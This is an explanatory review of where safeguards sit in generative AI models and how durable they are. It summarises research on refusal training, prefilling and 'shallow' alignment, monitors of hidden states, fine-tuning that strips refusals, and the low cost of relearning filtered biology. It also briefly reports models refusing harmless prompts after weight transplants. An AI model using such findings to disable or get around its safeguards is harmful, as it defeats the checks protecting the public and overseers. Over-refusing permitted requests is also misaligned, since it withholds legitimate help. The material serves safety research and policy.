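# Built-in and added safeguards in generative AI models, and how developers could be required to prove that they work

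## Where a safeguard can sit in a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Some of what it could produce is illegal or dangerous, such as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), nude pictures of real people made without their consent, or working instructions for a chemical weapon. Developers try to stop such content at several places. They can keep it out of the data the model learns from, train the model to refuse requests for it, or add filters around the finished model.

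People commonly divide safeguards into those built into the model and those added around it, such as filters. The division has begun to matter in law because the European Union now bans certain systems that lack adequate safeguards. If built-in safeguards are more reliable, a regulator might insist on them. Otherwise, it could ask only for proof that the product is safe, wherever the safeguards sit.

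### How a model becomes a product

The core of a generative model is a long list of numbers called weights. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) prints the first ten weights of Meta's language model Llama 3 70B, which begin 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004. The code that runs the model is under 300 lines long and does little more than multiply lists of numbers together and add up the results.

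The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The program takes in a stretch of text, predicts the next word, and shifts the weights slightly to bring its prediction closer to the real next word. The first and largest stage, pretraining, goes through billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by over 100 experts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. A developer therefore cannot simply find the entry for nerve agents in the weights and delete it.

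Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a product a company can sell. Developers train the model on sample answers, then reward outputs that score well with human raters or automatic checks. At this stage they also train it to refuse certain requests. In 2024 Howard estimated that pretraining took more than 99% of the computing time. The share has probably fallen since, because developers now get more of their improvements from post-training.

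Image generators go through the same stages, with captioned pictures in place of plain text. One component turns the words of a request into numbers, and the main network starts from random noise and refines it, step by step, into a picture that fits the request. The sample code for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev*, an image generator that anyone can download, runs 50 steps, with a comment that 28 can be a good compromise.

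A model is one part of a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Companies also differ in how much access they give to the model itself. In a closed release, the weights stay on the company's computers, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface (API). The API sometimes lets them fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, run them on a private machine and change them. Most developers of open-weight models do not release the training data or training code, so "open source" is usually the wrong name for these models. A company can quickly replace a closed model, but it cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

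### A prohibited request to a chatbot

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. The developer's first chance to prevent an answer was when it chose the training data and could have removed documents on the subject. After pretraining, it could have trained the model to refuse such requests or attempted "unlearning", which is further training meant to suppress a particular capability. The effects of these steps are already in the model's weights when the user sends the request.

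In a hosted product, the request then passes through several more safeguards. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a separate guard model reads the prompt before the main model receives it, and a guard model reads the response before the user does. Each check requires an extra run of the guard model. The developer can also put standing instructions (a system prompt) ahead of the user's words. While the main model is generating, a monitor can watch its written-out reasoning or its hidden states, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to each word. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) presents monitors for 29 open models. These monitors convert hidden states into a running signal about the intent of the query and the safety of the reply. If all these safeguards fail, the company can still consult its logs and close the account.

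If the same user downloads an open-weight model instead, the developer has no account to close and no log to read. The developer may have supplied filters with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. That leaves only the safeguards built into the model through the choice of data and the training.

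### A prohibited request to an image generator

A request for a sexual image of a real person goes through similar stages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes them for a closed product (the company has since listed a version 2.6 among its *Deployment safety* documents). OpenAI first runs classifiers over the training data to reduce explicit material, including sexual content involving minors. When a user makes a request, a language model checks it against company policy before the image model receives anything. A second model, trained to reason about content rules, then examines the text and any uploaded photographs, and later the finished picture. OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards for biological misuse and suspends some accounts.

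OpenAI calls the first of the checks on a request an "upstream refusal", although the image model has no part in it. Apart from the data filtering, every stage in that sequence lies outside the image model's weights. On prompts that OpenAI designed to produce prohibited sexual images, one version of the system blocked 89.1%, returned a harmless picture for 10.4% and let 0.52% through. These figures therefore describe the whole system. They don't show what the image model would have drawn with the blocking switched off, which anyone who held the weights could find out.

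*Capable, Open, and Safe* (Black Forest Labs, 2026) describes the safeguards on FLUX.2, the company's predecessor to FLUX 3. FLUX 3 was placed on the European market in July (Black Forest Labs, 2026). For FLUX.2, the company filters nudity, pornography and known CSAM from the pretraining data. It then fine-tunes the model several times to suppress certain concepts, whether a user enters a text prompt or asks it to edit an uploaded photograph. The company supplies filters with the weights, and the licences on its most capable open models require users to run them. These licences do not technically prevent users from running the models without the filters, however, and the smallest FLUX.2 models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what people use the software for.

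### Two distinctions in one phrase

"Built in or added" conflates two distinctions. One is whether the safeguard lies inside or outside the model's weights. The other is whether the model can still produce the unwanted output. Capability removal aims to make the model unable to produce it, while refusal training leaves the capability in place but makes a refusal the likely output for certain kinds of request.

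A safeguard can make a system unable to do something or make it refuse, and either kind can sit inside or outside the model's weights. Removing chemical weapons papers from the training data affects the weights and is meant to leave the model unable to help with such weapons. Refusal training also changes the weights, but they may still contain everything needed for the answer. A system prompt that forbids a subject sits outside the weights and tries to make the model refuse. Cutting off a program's internet access also happens outside the weights, but it leaves the system unable to post anything online, whatever the model outputs.

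Refusal training causes most of the confusion about which safeguards are built in, because it changes the weights but comes late in training. Many researchers count it as built in. *EGS* (2026), on chatbots for education, lists training on sample answers and on human feedback as "intrinsic" safety and treats guardrails as a complement to it. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) makes the same distinction between "endogenous" safety, which comes from training the model, and "exogenous" safety, which comes from a separate classifier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places data curation and refusal training together among safeguards "baked into the model parameters". There is good reason to count refusal training as built in, because anyone who copies the weights also copies the refusal behaviour, which cannot be removed by deleting a file.

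Other researchers regard refusal training as an added safeguard. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) calls it "post-hoc" and describes safety as built in only when the work is done during pretraining. Its slogan, that alignment is not unlearning, means that later training changes how a model responds without removing the harmful material it has already learned. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "native safety" for safety that a model acquires in pretraining. It argues that post-training uses comparatively little data and often changes the weights only modestly, so later training for an unrelated purpose can overwrite the safety it added.

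The two camps agree about what happens in training, but one is concerned with whether a safeguard is copied along with the model and the other with whether it lasts. Even under the second usage, a safeguard added early in training may leave a model unwilling, rather than unable, to produce harmful content. Maini and colleagues rewrote many harmful web pages, rather than just deleting them, to keep the information and explain its context. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses. A good part of what their model learned early was therefore unwillingness. Shang and colleagues include resistance to later fine-tuning in their definition of native safety, so the claim that native safety is durable is partly true by definition, and someone still has to measure how durable it is in any particular model.

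*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) counts classifiers on a model's inputs and outputs as "intrinsic", and the SingProbe report uses the same word for its monitors of hidden states. Yet anyone running the model can leave out either one without changing its weights. Howard goes to the opposite extreme and holds that developers can build safeguards into a system but not into a model. His example is Dolphin, a modified version of the Chinese model Qwen 2. Its makers fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time, and its answers on Taiwan and Xinjiang departed completely from the official Chinese line. This is good evidence that a little fine-tuning can undo trained-in answers, but weak evidence about models that never saw the relevant material.

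Safeguards are better classified as built-in or added by their location than by how deeply they are embedded in the model, because location is easier to check. A built-in safeguard is in the model's weights, so every copy of the model includes it. An added safeguard is outside the weights and can be removed without changing the model. Refusal training is therefore built in, though experiments are needed to determine how deeply it is embedded.

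### Four questions that a test can answer

Whether a safeguard still works without outside filters shows whether it is built into the model's weights. An open-weight model ordinarily runs without those filters. A closed model could run without them if someone stole its weights, but no such theft had been publicly confirmed by December 2025.

A safeguard may not survive further training, even on harmless data. Customers fine-tune open models, and some closed ones, for ordinary tasks such as legal drafting or medical notes. When Shang and colleagues fine-tuned a small refusal-trained model on school mathematics problems, the success rate of harmful requests rose by 11.58 percentage points.

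A safeguard's resistance to deliberate training on prohibited data is a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can hope only to make the work onerous. A claim that a safeguard is built in may not address how well it resists such training. Black Forest Labs calls its measures "embedded" and expects them to be harder to get around than those of other models, but its evaluation could not directly measure how well they withstand adversarial fine-tuning.

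Finally, safeguards differ in whether they still work when the request itself supplies the prohibited information. A model that lacks information about biological threats can still answer questions about them if the user pastes in a scientific paper, as Casper and colleagues report from earlier work. A chatbot with web search may retrieve the paper without being asked. Similarly, an image model trained without any pictures of a particular woman can still alter a photograph of her that a user uploads. Refusal training could work better in these cases than keeping information out of the model, because the model can respond to the purpose of a request whether or not it already has the information.

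The table gives the answers one would expect from how each safeguard works. They are predictions, and the experimental evidence may overturn them.

| Safeguard | Expected without outside filters | Expected after harmless training | Expected after training on prohibited data | Expected when the request supplies the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data (built in; aims at inability) | Holds | Holds | Relearning is slower but possible | Fails |
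| Refusals and rewritten text in pretraining (built in; largely unwillingness) | Holds | Mostly holds | Uncertain | Holds |
| Refusal training after pretraining (built in; unwillingness) | Holds | Weakens | Fails | Holds |
| Unlearning or suppressing concepts after pretraining (built in; aims at inability) | Holds | May weaken | Fails | Uncertain |
| Filters on requests and outputs (added) | Fails by definition | Holds while in place | Holds while in place | Holds while in place |
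| Monitors of hidden states (added) | Fails by definition | May weaken as the hidden states shift | May weaken as the hidden states shift | Holds while in place |

If these expectations are right, data filtering and refusal training fail in different circumstances, which is an argument for using both. The filters do well in three of the four columns, but only while someone keeps them running. A company that hosts its own model can do this itself, but one that publishes the weights has to rely on whoever downloads them.

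## Training a finished model to refuse

Post-training greatly changes how a model handles dangerous requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to two versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B. The base model, which had only been pretrained, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. The chat version, which Meta had trained further, gave no harmful answers.

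A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Refusal training shifts these probabilities. Developers have three main ways to do this, which they often combine.

### Examples, comparisons and rules

The simplest way to teach a finished model to refuse is to train it on example refusals. People, or another model, write refusals to a few thousand harmful requests, and training raises the probability of each token in the written refusal, given the request and the tokens before it. Training does this by reducing the loss, which is the sum of −ln *p* over those tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each. A token with probability 0.05 adds 3.0 to the loss, while one with probability 0.95 adds 0.05. The probabilities at any position must add up to 1, so making "I cannot"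 more likely leaves less probability for compliant openings.

In a preference comparison, a rater chooses the better of two answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict the raters' choices, and the main model then trains to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and widens the gap between the two answers directly. In both methods, as Yuan, Zeng and colleagues pointed out in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024), the objective specifies only the difference between the answers. Suppose a model initially gives a certain refusal a probability of 0.02 and a harmful answer 0.10. Training could move these to 0.50 and 0.05, or to 0.01 and 0.001. The ratio of refusal to harmful answer rises fiftyfold in both cases and the DPO loss is the same, but in the second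 case the refusal has become less likely, and the lost probability has gone to answers that no rater compared.

Reinforcement learning can also work from written rules. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them against the rules, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The grader can be another model, which saves much of the human labelling. Because the answers come from the model itself, this method mostly strengthens those it already produces some of the time. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) concludes that a model trained this way can still produce harmful content, but is less likely to. The paper infers this from studies of reasoning, but later training easily brings harmful answers back, which supports the conclusion.

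### A change in the first few words

Llama 2's chat version began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Much of the model's safety comes from these stock openings. When Qi and colleagues started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had received no refusal training, but it had learned in pretraining that a text beginning as a refusal usually continues as one.

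To see where in an answer the trained model departs from the base model, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. If *P*(*w*) is the trained model's probability for token *w* at some position and *Q*(*w*) is the base model's, the divergence at that position is

*D* = Σ *P*(*w*) × ln(*P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*)),

summed over all tokens. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The invented figures below reduce the vocabulary to three entries and compare the start of an answer with the twentieth token of a harmful one.

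| Next token | Base model, position 1 | Trained model, position 1 | Base model, position 20 | Trained model, position 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that refuses | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| One that complies | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Anything else | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

At position 1 the divergence is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.10) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.60) + 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.30), or 1.98 − 0.07 − 0.11 = 1.80. At position 20 the same calculation gives about 0.005, which is nearly 400 times smaller.

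Qi and colleagues found this general pattern in real Llama and Gemma models, which diverged from their base models far more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. They called it shallow safety alignment. If an answer gets past its opening without a refusal, the trained model continues much as the base model would. The usual training methods do little to prevent this. People who write example refusals do not naturally write ones that start by complying and then stop. In RLHF, a model that always refuses at once almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises it for what would follow.

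*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why almost all the learning happens at the start of a refusal. When a model trains on an example, the push on the correct token's score equals 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. Once "I cannot" is in place, the model might already give the next token a probability of 0.98, which leaves a push of only 0.02. Lyu and colleagues prove a more general result for both example training and DPO. If the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, a change in the weights can alter the later predictions only in proportion to √(2ε), and this roughly holds over a limited number of training steps.

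Real models satisfy the assumption only loosely. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the next token rises steeply after the opening but levels off at around 0.5, and with ε that large the bound no longer limits anything. The theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Learning* (2025) had already attributed the effect to a training signal that weakens as the answer goes on.

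### Refusals that begin late

Qi and colleagues tried to make refusals less shallow by adding training examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Lyu and colleagues later compared this deeper training with ordinary refusal training on Llama 2's chat version. They gave each model answers that had already gone partly wrong and counted how often the result was harmful. The rate was 75% to 86% after ordinary training. After the deeper training, it was 4% to 21% for the kind of faulty answer used in training and 18% to 34% for a kind that was not. When the researchers trained on the second kind, its rate fell to between 3% and 6%. Deeper training helps, but part of the gain depends on which failures the developer includes in the training examples.

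Other recent methods also affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents preference comparisons in stages. Between token positions 20 and 100, it suppresses unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models with rewards that can be checked automatically, and reports a KL divergence that stays high throughout answers to safety prompts and low on general ones. A high divergence shows that training changed the later tokens, but not that it made them safe. Still, these results suggest that shallowness comes from the usual training methods rather than a fixed limit of post-training. Models also seem to have the information they need to refuse late in an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that hidden states distinguish harmful answers more clearly as the answer grows longer, at least at special marker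 tokens inserted into the text.

### Which layers carry refusal

A language model passes its hidden states through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each position separately. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training to see which weights transferred refusal.

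Their largest test used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. Copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights produced 8. The researchers also copied MLP weights in blocks of four layers, adding the most effective remaining block at each step. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches across two pairs of models. Copying that block alone produced only 13 refusals out of 100, so refusal is concentrated there but also depends on other layers. Six blocks produced 64 refusals and all seven produced 61, so the effects of the blocks do not simply add up.

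The model that received the MLP weights also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, while no other large transplant caused more than 7 such refusals. The researchers had selected prompts on which the two original models disagreed, so 33% is not the rate of over-refusal to expect in ordinary use. The models in both pairs were also small, with 7 to 8 billion weights each, and larger models may be organised differently.

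### What harmless fine-tuning does to refusals

Customers can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to, as Shang and colleagues' experiment with school mathematics showed. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Most runs used 1,600 harmless examples and LoRA, a method that reduces computation by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose by at least 10 percentage points.

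The effect on refusal depended heavily on the type of data. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, by a median of 22 points. A set of programming instructions weakened it in 15 of 21 runs. Medical questions never did, and mathematics problems did in only one model, OLMo 2 13B. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, weakened refusal more than LoRA. Two models that had fulfilled 0.7% and 3.1% of harmful requests fulfilled between 41% and 84% after full fine-tuning on instruction data. Results varied by as much as 26 points between runs that differed only in their random seed, so a developer can learn little about one run by testing another.

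Cao and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier on each original model's hidden states and applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifier worked about as well on all 138 fine-tuned models as on the originals. At the last token before the answer begins, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusals. A classifier can't show how a model uses the information in its hidden states, but these results fit the idea that fine-tuning leaves the recognition of harm intact and weakens the link between that recognition and the start of the answer.

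Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report an even faster collapse, from almost no harmful answers to as many as 85.7% after training on 100 harmless examples. Comparable training reduced accuracy on science questions by only about 10%. Randomly chosen examples did about as much damage as those that conflicted most with the safety training, so screening out the conflicting ones would not have prevented the collapse.

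The two groups disagree about where the damage occurs. Guo and colleagues place it in the MLPs of the last layers, where refusal became much more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Cao and colleagues see the change begin between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. Different methods may explain part of the disagreement. One of Guo's tests swaps hidden states between models, and because a late hidden state already contains the results of every earlier layer, the test favours placing the damage in late layers.

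Harmless fine-tuning does not always weaken refusal. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B to sort news stories by topic, and the share of its answers that were harmful on one standard test rose only from 7% to 8%. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) examined published models that other people had fine-tuned. Seven derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B scored about 3 points lower on safety, on average, than Meta's own chat version (4.9 points lower if the base model is included in the group), though one derivative scored 6 points higher. A group of Qwen models showed no average loss. These averages do not isolate the effect of harmless fine-tuning, because the researchers deliberately included some unsafe variants.

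Results can conflict even for the same model and data. In Cao's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B fulfilled at most 1.4% of harmful requests after training on mathematics or medical questions. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) reports between 33% and 39% after LoRA training on the same two datasets. Both teams used some of the same harmful requests, so the gap is more likely due to differences in how they trained the model than to the choice of test. Such training can weaken refusals, but nobody can yet predict by how much from the dataset alone.

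### Defences during fine-tuning

RefusalGuard, Asif and Amiri's method, first identifies the directions in a model's hidden states that are associated with refusal. During fine-tuning, it penalises changes along those directions and allows changes along others. After fine-tuning with RefusalGuard on mathematics, medical or general data, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to about 4% to 6% of test requests, compared with 33% to 40% after ordinary LoRA. The method lowered task accuracy by about 2 points. A stronger penalty protects refusals better but lowers task performance more. In a separate series of runs, raising the penalty from zero to the highest setting cut harmful answers from 41% to 7% and lowered the task score from 0.781 to 0.749.

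Wang and colleagues protect the output instead. Their method, PACT, keeps the model's probabilities for 50 tokens, such as "I", "cannot" and "but", close to those of the original chat model. They tested it in a harder setting, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the 5,000 used for training. After ordinary training on mathematics in this setting, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 94.5% of one set of requests. PACT reduced this to 29.5% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Qi and colleagues' earlier defence, which limits how much training changes the first few tokens of an answer, left the figure at 80% and prevented the model from improving at mathematics.

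A defence that works on one model may not work as well on another. In the same comparison, a defence called Safe LoRA limited harmful answers to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B but allowed 57% on Gemma 2 9B. With another defence, AsFT, the rate was 7% on Llama 3.2 1B and 95% on Llama 3.1 8B. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA itself, and a training method designed to find less sensitive weights, slowed the early collapse but protected less as the amount of data grew.

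A model can also be repaired after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a small number of safety examples. Han and Takahashi's patch needs no training. They extract a safety direction once from the original chat model and add it to the weights of its derivatives. This raised the safety of the Llama group by about 8.5 points, more than the average loss. On Qwen models, the gains came with sharper losses in helpfulness or general ability. All these measures depend on the cooperation of whoever fine-tunes the model.

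### What refusal training does well

Refusal training lets a model use context to decide what to answer. A model trained this way can answer a first-aid question about a chemical and decline a request to make a weapon from it, while a model that never learned the chemistry can help with neither. Before fine-tuning, six of Cao's eight models fulfilled at most 3.1% of plainly worded harmful requests. Models still refuse some harmless requests, but developers can add those to the next round of training.

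A refusal can also identify which part of a request the model will not help with and include a safer alternative, whereas a simple filter may return only an error message. But the explanation should not be taken as the cause of the refusal, because in a shallowly trained model, much of the text after "I cannot" is what the base model would also have written after those words.

Finally, refusal training is easy to revise. One of Zong's models, RealSafe-R1-7B, used about 15,000 examples for safety training, a tiny fraction of the data used for pretraining. A developer that changes its policy can rewrite the examples or rules and train the existing model again. A change to the pretraining data takes effect only when the developer trains a new base model.

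## Removing prohibited knowledge from a language model's training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights. A developer can instead delete documents on a subject before pretraining, so the model never learns it. Public evidence on how well this works was scarce until recently, because a fair test requires pretraining at least two models, one with the documents and one without. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on models with 6.9 billion weights, under a computing contract of $476,000.

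Researchers tried to remove biology that could help someone make a biological weapon from the training data. To measure what the model still knew, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about related facts that are harmless in themselves, such as which viral vectors transfer genes efficiently.

### A keyword list and a classifier

The main training collection held about 410 million web documents, too many to check individually with a large model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore began with a text search that needed little computation. They had Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had marked as relevant, then check each term again for its connection to biological risk. The final list had 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in the training data without further review.

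A small classifier then gave each flagged document a probability of containing the unwanted knowledge, and the pipeline deleted any document that scored above 0.0105, or just over 1%. The researchers had trained the classifier on 198,184 labelled examples, including papers rewritten as lectures, articles and exams so that it recognised the subject outside journals. Building the pipeline and running both stages on all the data took 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model.

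The classifier identifies harmless documents that contain the keywords so that they can be kept. The "strong" filter omits the classifier and deletes every document the keyword list flags, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a final stage that contained more scientific papers. The "weak" filter uses the keyword list alone in the main stage and adds the classifier in the final stage, where the two together removed 4.96%. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so filtering did not reduce the amount of training text.

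### What the filtered models lost

| Test (% correct) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, answer options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, answer options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Guessing gives a score of 25% on both biology tests. When the model rated each answer without seeing the others, filtering lowered its score to about that level. When it saw all the options, filtering removed only 42% to 50% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, even though the researchers had already dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Filtering hardly changed general ability. But the unfiltered model was weak to begin with, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scored 64.6% on the first test. The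 experiment therefore removed a modest amount of knowledge.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the WMDP papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They did this both with LoRA and by changing all the weights, and the filtered models resisted throughout. For comparison, the researchers had treated the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as such post-training methods.

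Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. The filtered models had never learned the removed facts, and text about unrelated subjects cannot supply them. This resistance to harmless fine-tuning is filtering's clearest advantage over refusal training, which ordinary customers can weaken by accident.

Filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well against attacks that don't change the model's weights. Circuit breaking did better when the prompt included 16 sample questions and answers, while filtering did better on average against text strings that a program had optimised to defeat the model's safeguards. Using both gave the best protection overall.

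### When the request supplies the facts

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing knowledge if it is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, but adding circuit breaking stopped them from using it. When the researchers first fine-tuned the models on biology papers and then also supplied the abstract, every defence tested failed, including combinations of defences.

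This matters less if a search tool can find the paper, because a person could find it too and the model adds less. A model that can explain a difficult paper to a beginner may still add something, but the multiple-choice questions did not measure that.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with errors, subtle in one version and crude in another, and added the results to the last stage of pretraining. The models relearned the real biology slightly more slowly on one test, but the false papers often raised their scores on others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological vocabulary to guess better. The errors also differed from paper to paper, so they probably didn't teach the models a coherent false belief.

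### Removing words instead of documents

Deleting a document to remove prohibited content also removes everything else in it, even when the document is an article on water-saving farms that mentions E. coli once. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have measurable weapons knowledge, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the prohibited subject and biology as the related subject to preserve.

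The first filtering method tested leaves medical tokens in the model's context but does not adjust the weights to predict them. The second also replaces the tokens with a blank marker, so the model never sees them.

Developers need to identify which tokens are medical, but no large dataset labels every word. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's hidden states into features that people can often describe in words. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B and labelled the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with related neighbouring tokens. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels, which needed little enough compute to run on the whole training set.

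They estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered models did. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, filtering documents had the same effect as dividing the training computation by about 30, and replacing tokens had the same effect as dividing it by more than 7,000. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. They showed no noticeable loss in the humanities or in sciences other than biology, where token filtering slightly reduced performance.

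### How much training brings the knowledge back

The *Deep Ignorance* result has made filtering the favoured safeguard for open-weight models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls it one of the most durable defences available, because nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. However, people can still teach the model that capability, and later experiments suggest that this may be easier than the figure of 300 million tokens implies.

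In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents from the training data of a model with about one billion weights. Fine-tuning the model on 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of one novel, was enough to make it predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing a standard unlearning method, while undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

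These results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams used different tests. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions, while the other two teams counted a model as recovered once it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of such papers before it learns many facts. Glarou and Jaggi also tracked the loss on medical questions during fine-tuning, but they based their token counts only on the papers. The models also differed in size, subject and training. The figure of 300 million tokens comes from one test on one set of models, so a developer cannot assume it applies to its own models.

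Glarou and Jaggi also used the deleted medical documents in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of that text, making it less probable. The billion-weight model then needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, which is about 20 times as many as with filtering alone but still very little text. The increase was only threefold in their smallest model, so it may grow further with model size.

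Filtering has also become the usual safeguard for protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Most developers publish the weights. The developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, left out viral data to make the models less useful for designing pathogens. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this filtering by training models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins.

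In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it unchanged for others. The effect grew with model size because unfiltered models learned more about viruses as they got bigger, while filtered ones mostly did not. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, and the researchers could not establish a clear loss in any other family.

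Fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing proteins restored their average performance to that of the unfiltered model, and the most expensive case cost between $47 and $79 in computing. Fine-tuning on permitted data also helped. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it made up 63% of its original shortfall on viral ones, although an unfiltered model given the same training still performed better. Fine-tuning on harmless data is therefore not always as safe as it was in *Deep Ignorance*, where the harmless text had nothing to do with biology.

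The cost of recovery rose with model size and could become an obstacle for much larger models, but it currently isn't an obstacle for text models either. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full fine-tuning run from *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50. The data may be harder to get than the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. Protein sequences are mostly public, so this barrier hardly exists for them.

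Nobody has published such tests on models close in size to today's best. Larger models may learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses, or work out missing facts from what they know. O'Brien, who led the filtering work on *Deep Ignorance*, wrote in a forum post that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not keep working as models improve. He also worried that companies were treating it as a robust solution.

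### Why filtering suits knowledge better than manners

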